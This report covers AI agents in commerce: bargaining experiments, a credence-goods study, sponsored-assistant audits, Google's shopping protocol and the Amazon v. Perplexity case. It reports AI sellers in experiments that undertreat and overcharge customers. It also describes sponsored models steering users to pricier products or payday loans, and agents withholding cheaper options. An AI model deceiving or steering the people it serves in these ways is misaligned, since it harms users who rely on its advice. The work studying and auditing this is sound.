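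In each negotiation, a manufacturer can make a product for $30 a unit, and a retailer can sell it for $60. They bargain over how many units the retailer orders and how much it pays in total. Only the retailer knows whether demand will be high or low. If it orders too few units, both companies miss profitable sales. A skilled agent can therefore increase the total surplus as well as its own share, unlike an agent that only haggles over the price of a used bike.

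Better models did increase the total surplus. Pairs of top models achieved 98.9 percent of the greatest possible surplus, middle models 96.4 percent and the lowest tier 91 percent. All of the agents had instructions to reject contracts that would lose money for one side, but the lowest-tier models agreed to such contracts in 19.2 percent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 percent for the middle tier and none for the top. Most of these contracts came from GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5 14B, which don't reason through a problem before answering.

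The researchers then paired OpenAI's top model, GPT-5.2, with the smaller GPT-5-mini. The table shows what share of the surplus the buyer kept:

| | Seller has GPT-5-mini | Seller has GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer has GPT-5-mini** | 41.9% | 35.2% |
| **Buyer has GPT-5.2** | 52.3% | 37.9% |

Having the better model helped both buyers and sellers, as in Project Deal. But switching to the better model gained a buyer 10.4 percentage points against the weaker seller and only 2.7 points against the stronger one. GPT-5.2 did well as a seller partly because it held out longer before agreeing.

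Between companies, a model's tier told the researchers much less about who would win. Here is the buyer's share when the three companies' top models faced each other and themselves:

| Buyer's model | GPT-5.2 sells | Gemini 3 Pro sells | Qwen3-Max sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.3% | 53.9% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59.1% | 61.2% | 91.4% |

(A few of these figures follow from averages and seller shares that the researchers report.)

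Qwen was the toughest buyer of the three models and by far the weakest seller, and GPT-5.2 was close to the reverse. When different buyers faced the same seller, Qwen kept the most surplus every time. The researchers describe Gemini as the strongest model in matches between companies, partly because its buyers kept 66.7 percent of the surplus on average, compared with about 60 percent for Qwen's. But Gemini's average includes its matches against Qwen, while Qwen's average leaves out its matches against itself.

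Someone who chose a single agent for its general ability could therefore get one that buys well but sells poorly. These rankings might change if delay were penalized, because Qwen took the most rounds to agree when it bargained with itself. They could also change with the next version of any of the models. The researchers do not know why the companies' models differ. The order of the three companies stayed the same when the agents exchanged only numbers instead of conversing.

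The principal's instructions mattered too. Each agent had a discount factor, a number that sets how much of a deal's value the agent loses with each round of delay:

value of a deal in round *t* = profit × δ^(*t* − 1)

A deal loses 10 percent of its value each round for an agent with δ = 0.9, and 60 percent for an agent with δ = 0.4. Both agents had both numbers. Buyers kept 70.9 percent of the surplus when they had 0.9 and the seller had 0.4, but 40.2 percent when the numbers were reversed. An agent that loses little by waiting can refuse a poor offer, and its opponent can anticipate this. In Project Deal, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no detectable effect.

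In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, four factors together explain 15 percent of the variation in how agents divided the surplus. Patience accounts for 90 percent of that explained variation and model tier for 8 percent. The four factors do not include the company that made the model. Patience mattered more than tier in this experiment, but these figures do not show that it decided most bargains.

### A small model that learned to sell

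A vendor can also train a model specifically to bargain. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with a 30-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, a small model by current standards. Their seller had one product and three possible buyers, each with a secret budget. It could send seven messages in total and no more than three to any one buyer, so it had to choose which buyers to focus on. The buyers could not see each other's conversations.

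The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a higher score. Breaking the rules, for example by offering to sell below cost, scored −1, and failing to sell scored 0. A sale scored:

seller's score = (agreed price − cost) ÷ (list price − cost), up to a maximum of 1

In one example, the score rose from 1.5 percent before training to 84.7 percent after. The product cost the seller $18.75 and had a list price of $34.99. The untrained seller spoke to one buyer and accepted $19. The trained seller asked all three buyers for the list price, then concentrated on the one that kept raising its bid, from $10.45 to $18 and then to $32.50, even though the seller had not lowered its price.

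The buyers in the two runs had different hidden budgets, so the example does not isolate the effect of training. It also makes the seller's share of the surplus look larger than it was. The buyer would have paid up to $38.37, so at $32.50 the seller got about 70 percent of the surplus and the buyer about 30 percent.

The averages are more reliable. The first test used 128 products that the seller had not seen in training. In a second, harder test, five buyers with a wider range of budgets chose their opening bids freely.

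| Test and seller | Attempts ending in a sale | Average score per sale | Average gain over all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test, untrained Qwen3 | 35.5% | 4.8% | 2% |
| First test, GPT-5.1 | 68.0% | 18.1% | 12% |
| First test, trained Qwen3 | 82.8% | 70.0% | 58% |
| Harder test, untrained Qwen3 | 73.7% | 18.6% | 14% |
| Harder test, GPT-5.1 | 95.1% | 42.1% | 40% |
| Harder test, trained Qwen3 | 70.7% | 77.0% | 54% |

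(The last column multiplies the first two and leaves out penalties for breaking the rules. GPT-5.1 ran with its reasoning set to high.)

Training clearly helped the seller, even against GPT-5.1, a much more capable general model. But the trained seller's lead shrank from 46 percentage points to 14 in the harder test, where it sold to fewer customers, charged higher prices and earned the vendor more profit.

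Much of the improvement came from choosing which buyer to sell to. In the first test, 99.5 percent of the trained seller's sales went to the buyer with the largest budget. The figure for GPT-5.1 was 38.2 percent, even though it contacted almost every buyer. The trained seller learned to keep asking for the list price and watch who bid more. A buyer agent that raises its offer without getting anything in return helps such a seller discover the buyer's limit.

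The buyers had some skill, since Liu and colleagues used a version of Qwen3 that had already been trained to bargain with a single seller. The setting still favoured the seller, who had three potential customers for one product. The office manager is in the opposite position when several caterers want her order, and her agent could use the same tactic by asking each for a quote and pursuing the most flexible caterer. The researchers did not train buyers to respond to the new seller, so the study does not show how long the seller's advantage would last.

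A vendor that makes thousands of sales can spread the cost of training an agent over all of them, while a person buying one sofa cannot. The company that provides the buyer's agent could train it on behalf of all its users. Whether the company has a reason to do so depends on how it earns money, particularly if users cannot tell that their agents bargain badly.

### When both sides upgrade

Project Deal's estimates show what happens to the price of an item as each side switches from Haiku to Opus:

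| | Buyer has Haiku | Buyer has Opus |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller has Haiku** | starting price | $2.45 lower |
| **Seller has Opus** | $2.68 higher | $0.23 higher |

Each side gets a better price by upgrading its agent, whatever the other side does. If both upgrade, the price ends up almost where it started, and both pay for a more expensive model. People might still upgrade because whoever is left with the weaker agent gets a worse price.

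Upgrading both agents equally may still favor one side. When both sides switched from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2 in the supply contracts, the buyer's share of the surplus fell from 41.9 to 37.9 percent. The total surplus grew a little, but by a rough calculation the buyer's portion still fell from about 39 to about 37 percent of the greatest possible surplus. This is a small change in one pair of models and may not apply to others.

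Better models help more when the loss comes from a mistake. An agent that orders the right quantity can leave both companies better off, and one that stays within its budget protects its principal whichever model the seller uses. The competence view is right about these errors, which were much rarer in the stronger models. It is less useful to someone whose agent makes no obvious error and still gets the smaller share.

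That person could try to match every upgrade, or she could buy where bargaining matters less, at fixed public prices or through sealed quotes. None of these experiments tested whether such rules would narrow the gap between people with strong and weak agents. Anthropic's design could test this if two of its four markets let agents haggle and the other two used sealed offers.

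## Steering, upselling and withholding by agents that both advise and sell

Sealed quotes and fixed prices help a buyer who knows what to ask for. Someone whose laptop won't start usually doesn't know what it needs, and the shop that diagnoses the fault also sells the repair.

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) contrasts this position with ordinary purchases. A shopper can inspect clothes before buying them and judge a wine after drinking it. With a credence good, she can tell whether her problem has gone away, but not whether she needed everything the expert sold her, and sometimes not even what work the expert did.

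An expert can exploit this by overtreating (doing more than the problem requires) or undertreating (doing too little to solve it). An expert who does the right work can still overcharge by billing for extra work they didn't do. Dulleck and colleagues cite a US Department of Transportation survey, which estimated that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary, and a Swiss study in which ordinary people were a third more likely than doctors and their families to have one of seven major operations.

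### A database repair with a charge for every call

Suppose an online shop's database has slowed down, and the shop's buyer agent hires a remote agent to repair it. The remote agent charges 50 cents per call, or operation on the database, and each call costs the agent's operator 10 cents. If the database only lacks an index, which helps it find records quickly, the repair takes 20 calls. If a table is damaged, the remote agent must rebuild it, which takes 200 calls and would also supply a missing index. The shop may also be able to switch on a free setting that creates the index automatically.

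| What the remote agent does | Bill | Operator's cost | Operator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the free setting (1 call) | $0.50 | $0.10 | $0.40 |
| Adds the index (20 calls) | $10 | $2 | $8 |
| Rebuilds the table (200 calls) | $100 | $20 | $80 |
| Adds the index but bills for 200 calls | $100 | $2 | $98 |

If the database only lacks an index, rebuilding the table is overtreatment. The shop pays $90 more than necessary, of which $18 covers useless work and $72 is extra profit for the operator. Adding the index but billing for 200 calls is overcharging. If the table is damaged, adding only the index and billing for 200 calls is also undertreatment, because the database stays slow.

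The remote agent can also raise its operator's profit from 40 cents to at least $8 without making a false statement, by not mentioning the free setting. The buyer agent then sees a fast database and a bill, as it would if the paid repair had been necessary.

A flat fee would not make the remote agent impartial. At $60 for any repair, the operator would make $58 by adding an index and $40 by rebuilding the table, so it would gain by doing too little. The operator would be indifferent between the two repairs only if both earned the same profit, for example if it charged its costs plus $30. For the free setting to be equally attractive, the operator would also have to earn $30 for a diagnosis that leads to no repair. The buyer agent would need to know the operator's costs to check whether the profits were equal.

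The buyer's agent could instead buy the diagnosis from an agent that sells no repairs. If the diagnosis costs $5 and prevents a $90 loss whenever the repairer would have overtreated, it pays for itself once the chance of overtreatment exceeds about 6 percent. But if the diagnosing agent earns referral fees from repairers, it has divided loyalty too.

### Overcharging for text

Many customers of AI companies already pay by the token, a fragment of text that a language model reads or writes, but they can't easily check how many tokens they are buying. The same words can be divided into different numbers of tokens. Customers receive the words and rely on the provider to report how many tokens it took to produce them.

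*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that this gives a provider a reason to report a longer token sequence than its model produced. If the provider had to disclose how likely its model was to produce each token, an auditor could reject implausible divisions of the text into tokens. The provider could not then expect to find the longest plausible division in a reasonable computing time, but it could still overcharge by using a fast method, presented in the paper, that finds plausible sequences at least as long as the true one. The extra revenue exceeds the cost of running the method.

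This shows that companies have an opportunity to cheat, but it isn't evidence that any has done so. Charging by the character would remove the opportunity, because customers can count characters themselves. It would still reward long answers, much as charging per call rewards the longer repair.

### A market where AI agents diagnose and sell

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) tested whether AI agents cheat in a credence-goods market and whether AI customers can protect themselves. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 acted as both seller and customer.

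In each market, four sellers compete for four customers. Each customer is equally likely to have a small or a big problem and does not know which. The small treatment costs the seller 2 points and solves only small problems. The big treatment costs 6 and solves both kinds. A solution is worth 10 points to the customer, who must pay even if the treatment fails. Customers who stay out of the market receive 1.6 points.

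Each seller posts a price for each treatment, in whole numbers from 1 to 11. Customers see all the prices and choose a seller or stay out. The seller diagnoses the problem perfectly and at no cost, then chooses a treatment and which of its two prices to charge.

Erlei and Meub gave the sellers one of four objectives: none, maximising their own payoff, caring only about fairness between themselves and the customer, or maximising the two parties' combined payoff. The instructions called the parties "Player A" and "Player B" and avoided moral language. The researchers ran 50 single-round markets for each combination of objective and rule. In the longer version, they ran 15 markets of 16 rounds for each combination.

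### What each rule should do

Without any rule, a selfish seller always gives the small treatment and charges the big price. This solves only half the problems, so a customer should expect:

½ × 10 − big price = 5 − big price

Customers are better off buying than staying out only if the big price is 3 or less. Trade can happen at that price, but customers with big problems pay and get nothing in return.

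Liability requires the seller to solve the problem. In the database example, the shop would pay only if the database reached an agreed speed. This prevents undertreatment but not overcharging. In the game, sellers would still charge the big price every time, but competition should push that price down to 5, leaving the customer with 5 points.

Verifiability requires the seller to charge for the treatment it gave, as a reliable log of calls would do for the database. This prevents overcharging, but the seller can still pick the wrong treatment if that earns more. It will choose the right one only if the two margins are equal:

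big price − 6 = small price − 2

Prices of 7 and 3 satisfy this, with a profit of 1 either way. A customer who understands the incentive should prefer a seller with these prices to one whose small treatment is more profitable.

In this study, reputation means that customers can recognise sellers over the 16 rounds, though they learn only from their own purchases. A seller that cheats may lose a customer's later business, but this threat weakens towards the end, and economic theory predicts that it fails altogether when everyone is selfish and knows when the game ends. Reputation also protects poorly against overtreatment, because overtreatment still fixes the customer's problem.

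### Single encounters

Without rules, sellers with no objective and selfish sellers always planned to give the small treatment and charge for the big one. They asked around 7 or 8 for the big treatment, and no customers bought. Sellers told to be fair mostly planned honest treatment but charged too much to attract anyone. Only sellers that maximised the combined payoff found customers, and their average prices were 2 and 6.

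The customers' choices under verifiability suggest that they looked at prices more than incentives. Sellers with no objective asked 4 for the small treatment and 7 for the big one, which made the small treatment more profitable. A customer should have expected that treatment every time and an average payoff of 1, less than the 1.6 for staying out. Every customer bought. Selfish sellers asked 5 and 9, which earned them 3 points either way, and nobody bought. (Avoiding them was sensible, as it happens, because many of them planned to cheat even though they had nothing to gain.)

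With liability, every customer bought from every kind of seller. Selfish sellers and those with no objective charged 8 for either treatment, so customers kept only about a third of the 6-point average gain. Erlei and Meub did not test liability over 16 rounds, which might have let competition lower these prices.

### Sixteen rounds, and a comparison with people

Dulleck and colleagues had earlier run the same game with 936 students, so Erlei and Meub could compare AI agents with people. These are the results over 16 rounds without liability, verifiability or reputation:

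| Sellers | Customers who bought | Big problems undertreated | Overcharging | Average price | Profit per seller | Profit per customer | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 73% | 79% | 5.35 | 2.36 | 1.21 | 13% |
| AI, no objective | 77% | 100% | 62% | 4.66 | 2.04 | 1.61 | 47% |
| AI, own payoff | 67% | 100% | 99% | 3.95 | 1.31 | 2.50 | 50% |
| AI, fairness | 100% | 2% | 4% | 4.37 | −0.01 | 5.55 | 89% |
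| AI, combined payoff | 100% | 6% | 7% | 3.43 | −0.82 | 6.23 | 87% |

AI sellers lowered their prices over the first rounds, and most customers then bought. Customers also concentrated on the cheapest seller, so an AI seller that had any customers served about three at a time, compared with 1.5 for human sellers.

Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the market achieved:

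efficiency = (total income − income without trade) ÷ (greatest possible income − income without trade)

The human and AI figures are not comparable because human sellers, unlike AI sellers, also received 1.6 points when they did not trade. Together, four customers and four sellers earned 14.28 points per round when they were people and 14.60 when they were AI agents with no objective. Their scores were 13 and 47 percent despite these similar incomes because the formula subtracts 12.8 points for people and only 6.4 for AI agents.

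The AI efficiency figures have another flaw. If sellers undertreat every big problem and half of all problems are big, total income cannot exceed about 12 points a round. Erlei and Meub report higher totals in several of these markets, including 20.2 points when sellers had no objective and customers could recognise them. The reported prices and payoffs imply that the share of small problems among customers of the two dishonest kinds of seller ranged from about 40 to 73 percent, instead of staying near 50.

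The study found that reputation and verifiability had unpredictable effects on income, but much of this may be due to chance differences in how many customers had small problems. In all eight comparisons for these sellers, income was higher in the market with more such customers. The rates of undertreatment are more reliable because they count only customers with big problems.

### Which remedies worked

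The share of big problems that sellers undertreated changed with the rules among people, but hardly at all among dishonest AI sellers:

| Sellers | No reputation or verifiability | Reputation | Verifiability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% | 53% | 36% |
| AI, no objective | 100% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| AI, own payoff | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| AI, fairness | 2% | 5% | 0% | 2% |
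| AI, combined payoff | 6% | 3% | 3% | 13% |

Reputation failed mainly because AI customers did not use it. When selfish sellers were recognisable and no other rule applied, the four customers together earned 55 points over the 16 rounds, compared with the 102 they would have earned by staying out. Because the prices were low, they kept buying from sellers that had cheated them. People reacted more strongly in Dulleck and colleagues' markets without competition or liability, where customers bought 57 percent of the time after a successful treatment and 32 percent after an undertreatment.

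The AI result covers only cases where each user relies on their own experience. Pooling many users' results would make undertreatment easier to detect, but it would help detect overtreatment only if someone also checked a sample of the repairs.

Erlei and Meub conclude that verifiability is at best neutral for AI agents. It did not make dishonest sellers honest, but it probably protected their customers by lowering prices. A seller that gave the small treatment could no longer charge the price of the big one, so the average price fell from 4.66 to 2.70 for sellers with no objective and from 3.95 to 2.67 for selfish sellers. If half the problems had been small in every market, the customer's average payoff from a purchase would have risen from 0.3 to 2.3 points with sellers that had no objective and from 1.1 to 2.3 with selfish sellers.

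The evidence is strongest for liability. In markets with human participants and no competition, liability raised the share of customers who made a purchase from 45 to 82 percent, and efficiency from 18 to 84 percent. With both liability and competition, efficiency reached 92 percent. Among AI agents, every customer entered the single-round markets under liability.

But liability only works if someone can establish whether the seller solved the problem. It also would not stop the remote agent in the database example from rebuilding a table that only needed an index, because either fix would make the database fast. A reliable log would stop the agent from billing for calls it never made, but the unnecessary rebuild would then be its most profitable choice. To prevent that, the shop would also have to change the payment terms or get a separate diagnosis.

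### What the sellers' instructions changed

The objective in the seller's instructions affected honesty far more than reputation or verifiability did. Telling sellers to care about fairness or the combined payoff nearly eliminated undertreatment, which supports extending a duty of loyalty to remote agents that give advice. It also matters that sellers with no objective behaved much like selfish ones. A vendor would not have to tell its agent to cheat, at least in this game. (The prompt did ask the model to play a participant and find a strategy, which may have encouraged it to treat cheating as a legitimate move.)

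Sellers told to be fair overtreated between 25 and 39 percent of small problems, perhaps because the costlier treatment evened out the two parties' payoffs. Without verifiability, sellers that maximised the combined payoff set prices too low to cover their costs and lost money, which no vendor could keep doing. The study did not test telling sellers to make a profit but diagnose and bill honestly, an instruction a vendor might more plausibly give.

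Verifiability made fairness more attractive to sellers. Fair sellers earned 0.85 points a round with verifiability alone and 1.15 with reputation added, while selfish sellers earned 0.54 and 0.85. But every seller in a market had the same objective, so the comparison does not show whether a fair seller could survive against selfish rivals.

Other experiments suggest that a revenue goal makes agents less candid. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' grocery bargaining experiment, training a seller solely for profit made it less honest. In *Your Data, Their Profit*, her testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Owens (2026) describes an experiment in which Addison Wu and colleagues at the University of Washington and Princeton gave language models advertising and commercial incentives. By her account, the models consistently favoured the company over the user, steering people to more expensive products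 and even to payday loans.

Owens also cites Walmart's statement on an earnings call that customers who use Sparky, its AI assistant, spend roughly 35 percent more than those who don't. Upselling could explain the difference, but people with more to buy may also be more likely to ask for help. Walmart could find out by offering Sparky to a random half of its customers and comparing what the two halves spend and return.

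### The dispute over Google's shopping protocol

The same question arose in January 2026 about a standard that could connect buyer agents to much of online retail. Google announced the Universal Commerce Protocol on January 11 with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart. The protocol lets an agent find products, fill a basket, pay and track an order without a custom connection to each shop.

Owens, of Groundwork Collaborative, objected the same day. According to PPC Land's *Google's shopping AI sparks surveillance pricing debate* (2026), she wrote that the plan included "personalized upselling", in which companies would analyse people's chats to overcharge them. She warned that Google could merge search history, conversations with its AI and retailers' data.

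The Universal Commerce Protocol's documents give her concern some basis. The current *Roadmap* lists planned tools for "personalized recommendations and upsells based on user context" without explaining what "user context" includes. It describes the plans as a direction, not a commitment. The protocol's documentation describes a shopping agent as acting on behalf of its principal and includes an extension for recording a buyer's consent. It also promises businesses "full ownership of customer relationships".

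Google replied on January 13 that the claims about pricing were inaccurate. PPC Land quotes Google as saying that it forbids merchants to show higher prices on Google than on their own sites. Google described upselling as a standard way to show premium products and said the choice is the user's. It added that Direct Offers, a trial scheme for merchants, could lower a price or add a service such as free shipping but could not raise a price. Storyboard18's *Google’s AI shopping push sparks consumer backlash over fears of ‘surveillance pricing’* (2026) reports that Google also said its Business Agent, which talks to shoppers for retailers, cannot change prices based on an individual's data.

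This answers the charge that a merchant could use the protocol to show one shopper a higher price than its website does, but it doesn't rule out every kind of personalised price. Suppose a shop lists a thermometer for $40 on its website and offers it for $30 to shoppers who seem hesitant. A parent who has told an assistant that her child has a fever gets no discount and pays $40, a third more than the hesitant shoppers, even though the shop has followed Google's rule.

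Google's reply also does not rule out steering. An assistant could show the worried parent the $40 thermometer and leave out a $15 one that would do the job, even if both prices matched the website. Owens described a similar, hypothetical parent in her August testimony. She argued that shoppers cannot rely on a rule set by a platform whose paying customers are retailers.

The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren Sounds the Alarm on Google’s New AI Shopping Partnerships* (2026) summarises Warren's February letter to Google. It quotes Google as telling retailers that its AI agent would "plan, reason, and act" on their behalf. Warren asked whether Google would tell users when a retailer was upselling to them, and how users could opt out.

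### Optional upgrades and targeted ones

Suppose a caterer offers every customer lunch for $75, or $95 with dessert. An office manager's agent can compare the two and decline the dessert. But if that agent mentions that an important client is coming, the caterer's agent could use this information to remove the cheaper choice by presenting the $95 lunch as the standard menu.

If the caterer responds to the nut allergy by proposing an $85 lunch from a separate kitchen, that lunch costs more to prepare and meets a real need. From the client's visit, however, the caterer may learn mainly that the office manager would pay more. The two cases are not always easy to tell apart, since she might want better food for a client. Keeping the $75 lunch visible at its usual price would let her decide.

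A provider or consumer group could test a seller by sending it the same request many times and mentioning the client in only half of the messages. If the messages that mentioned the client brought higher prices or fewer cheap options, the seller would be using the mention against the client. The test needs many messages because a language model may answer the same request differently by chance.

A single buyer agent can take simpler precautions. It can get the full price list before it mentions the client, and it can ask directly whether a cheaper or free option would meet the request. A remote agent could then hide the free database setting only by lying or evading the question, and the shop would have the answer in writing.

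## Who the buyer's own agent is loyal to, and what the law requires

Three companies' agents place nearly all orders made by AI agents. Meta's Muse placed 51 percent of them in the week to November 22, SpaceX's Grok 24 percent and OpenAI's ChatGPT 22 percent, according to figures from the fraud-prevention firm Forter in etailment's *Meta Muse wickelt 51 Prozent der Agenten-Bestellungen ab* (2026). The market is still small. The consultancy Bain estimates that agents make 0.4 percent of the world's transactions, according to NDTV Profit. But if the market grows, how a few providers earn money will affect what many people buy.

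### Four ways to earn money from sellers

A provider can take a commission on each purchase, as Meta plans to do. Digiday's *Imagining the ad business hiding inside Meta’s Muse* reports that Muse users already pay $20 or $100 a month for heavier use.

A second source of income is advertising. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* reports that Meta says Muse contains no ads. However, Muse already helps Meta sell ads elsewhere. According to etailment, citing CNBC, Instagram sends people to Muse with the posts they have saved, many of which contain products or ads. Muse then helps them find the product again and buy it. A senior manager told CNBC that this raises the share of advertisers' audiences who buy. Muse may still compare shops honestly, but when the saved post is an ad, the ad has already determined which product Muse looks for.

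CNBC expects Muse to carry ads eventually, though several people told CNBC that Meta is under no financial pressure to add them. Digiday imagines Muse recommending one hotel and listing a few "sponsored" alternatives below it. Hotels could pay to be listed as alternatives but not to be recommended. According to *LLMAdBench* (2026), OpenAI and Perplexity similarly leave the assistant's answer unchanged and add the ad separately. This protects the user as long as she distinguishes the answer from the ad. If an agent buys without showing her either one, it has to make that distinction itself.

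A provider can also own the shop. Amazon's assistant, Alexa for Shopping, helps customers choose among products that Amazon profits from selling. Mint's *Amazon wants shoppers to use Alexa, not Meta's Muse* reports that US customers who use the assistant spend 50 percent more per order than those who don't, but this comparison is as hard to interpret as Walmart's figure for Sparky. Modern Retail's *Why Amazon is selling its AI-powered shopping tools to other retailers* (2026) gives a more telling figure, reporting that Amazon credited an earlier version, Rufus, with almost $12 billion a year in additional sales. That is about $40 a year for each of Rufus's more than 300 million users.

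Finally, providers and shops can negotiate over access. International Business Times Australia lists Walmart, Best Buy, Gap, Sephora and Wayfair among the retailers that agreed to connect with Muse. *Meta's shopping agent must fill its top 5 picks with well-known merchants* (Rijo, 2026) describes an instruction file for Muse that State of Brand had reported. Under these instructions, Muse checks at most three web stores per request and fills its top five picks with well-known merchants. Users can check out in the chat only if the item is in Meta's own catalogue.

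If the file is genuine, Muse would never compare the fourth store, even if it were the cheapest. Preferring well-known merchants could protect users from fakes like the $6 candle, so Meta may not intend it to favour its partners. But small shops would lose sales either way, and a user who saw only the result could not tell the reason for the preference.

The four kinds of income give a provider different reasons to favour a seller. Suppose three shops sell the same headphones, and that the fee and the margin are as follows:

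| Where the agent buys | User pays | Provider earns |
|---|---|---|
| Shop with no agreement | $120 | $0 |
| Partner that pays a 3 percent fee | $130 | $3.90 |
| Provider's own shop, with a 10 percent margin | $135 | $13.50 |

In this illustrative example, sending the user to the provider's own shop costs her $15 and earns the provider $13.50, so almost all of her loss becomes the provider's gain. Sending her to the partner costs her $10 and earns the provider less than $4. A provider that cares about its reputation has more reason to resist sending her to the partner than to its own shop.

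### Experiments with sponsored assistants

A sponsor's interest usually reaches a model through a company's standing instructions. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) discusses an example from OpenAI's published rules for its models. A shop called Acme tells its assistant to steer customers towards Acme's products. When a customer asks for a competitor's product, the assistant declines and offers to describe Acme's similar ones. OpenAI marks this answer as compliant. The answer is unobjectionable from a shop's own agent, which customers expect to represent the shop. But a model that follows such instructions for Acme may also follow them inside a buyer agent, which the user expects to shop around.

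In her Senate testimony, Owens described experiments by Addison Wu and colleagues in which models with such incentives favoured the company over the user. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeats four of those experiments on twelve models. Its main estimate for GPT-3.5 was within four percentage points of the original. It also reports three ways in which someone following the original description could run the experiments wrongly without noticing, so small differences between the two studies mean little.

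They then added a 30-token request, approximately, for a comparison table to the user's message. The preference for sponsored products disappeared in every model they tested, probably because the model has to list the sponsored product alongside cheaper ones before recommending anything.

This result supports the loyalty view more than the competence view. The models compared products fairly when the user asked, so the sponsor's instructions, rather than a lack of ability, had distorted their advice. The remedy is limited because a user who doesn't suspect a sponsor has no reason to ask for a table, and a provider could write instructions that anticipate the request. The researchers also make an exception for harmful sponsored products. A table of payday loans can help someone find the cheapest one, but they might be better off without a payday loan.

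An assistant can also favour a sponsor before it recommends anything. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) simulates a shopping assistant that asks about the user's needs and then passes the answers to a separate recommender. The recommender has no information about the sponsor. The sponsorship affects only the assistant's questions, which tend to be about features on which the sponsored product does well.

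Suppose two pairs of headphones cost the same. The sponsored pair runs for 40 hours, while the other runs for 20 hours and has noise cancelling. The user values each extra hour at $1 and noise cancelling at $50. If the assistant asks only about battery life, the user truthfully answers that longer is better, and the recommender picks the sponsored pair, which is the best choice given the information it has. She gains $20 worth of battery life but gives up noise cancelling worth $50 to her, so she is $30 worse off than with the other pair.

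An auditor who checked only the final ranking would find nothing wrong here. To find the problem, the auditor would have to change the sponsor, keep the user the same and see whether the assistant's questions changed. The researchers describe their work as a synthetic test rather than a measurement of what real consumers lose, and they include cases in which the sponsored product is the best one.

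Disclosure experiments have mostly dealt with ads that people can see. *LLMAdBench* compared ad placements, with and without a "Sponsored" label, while keeping the question, the answer and the ad the same. It measures which placement people prefer, but not whether the ad led anyone to a worse purchase. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026) proposes labels for answers that rely on commercially connected pages, such as those with affiliate links, which earn the page's owner a commission. It also warns that too many labels could backfire, and recommends testing whether users understand them and go on to look for alternatives.

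These experiments show what models do when a researcher gives them a sponsor, but they do not show that Muse, Alexa or ChatGPT favours one. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, points out that most earlier research put questions written by researchers directly to the models instead of using the apps that consumers use. A provider's own instructions, search tools and contracts with shops apply only in the app.

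### Amazon's dispute with outside agents

A buyer agent cannot include a shop in its comparisons if the shop blocks it. Amazon has tried to block several agents, and its case against Perplexity has produced the first ruling by a US federal appeals court on agents that shop for their users.

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. Judge Smith (2026) explains in *Amazon v. Perplexity* that when a user asks for a product on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions on where to go next. Before the release, Amazon had told Perplexity that its agents were not welcome. Perplexity decided not to send a signal that would have identified the Assistant and let Amazon block it.

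Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. It argued that Perplexity's servers direct the Assistant, so Perplexity itself enters Amazon's computers without permission. Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in a customer's address at checkout. A district court sided with Amazon in March 2026 and temporarily barred the Assistant.

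On August 4, the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. Smith and the two other judges found that Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. Under the statute, they reasoned, the user "accesses" Amazon, and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person". They also noted that the law is mainly criminal, so they must read it narrowly. Under Amazon's reading, ordinary customers might have committed a crime by helping Perplexity gain access.

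Amazon also argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, which would harm Amazon's reputation. The judges considered this harm too abstract, partly because customers had chosen to use the Assistant.

The ruling is narrow. The judges did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as for negligence, or whether different facts might show that it controls the Assistant closely enough to count as entering Amazon's servers itself. They also noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, therefore describes the ruling as only "a measure of protection" for developers.

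The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Ten days later, Amazon relied on its terms to block Meta's Muse. Muse users saw a message about "an unauthorized AI agent" and Amazon's Conditions of Use, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon had asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, but Meta had declined. Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself and seems to store customers' login details. Meta says it keeps them in secure storage, where Muse can use them without reading them.

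On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. At a hearing on November 20, the district judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By December 1, the judge had dismissed parts of the suit but allowed Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Those claims could succeed if Amazon's account of the facts is true, which Amazon has yet to prove.

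### When access depends on a deal

In its *Statement about Perplexity*, Amazon argues that outside agents should operate openly and respect a shop's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. The comparison has some force, because a shop has to handle returns and complaints when an agent orders the wrong thing, and it can hardly manage fraud if it does not know which visitors are agents.

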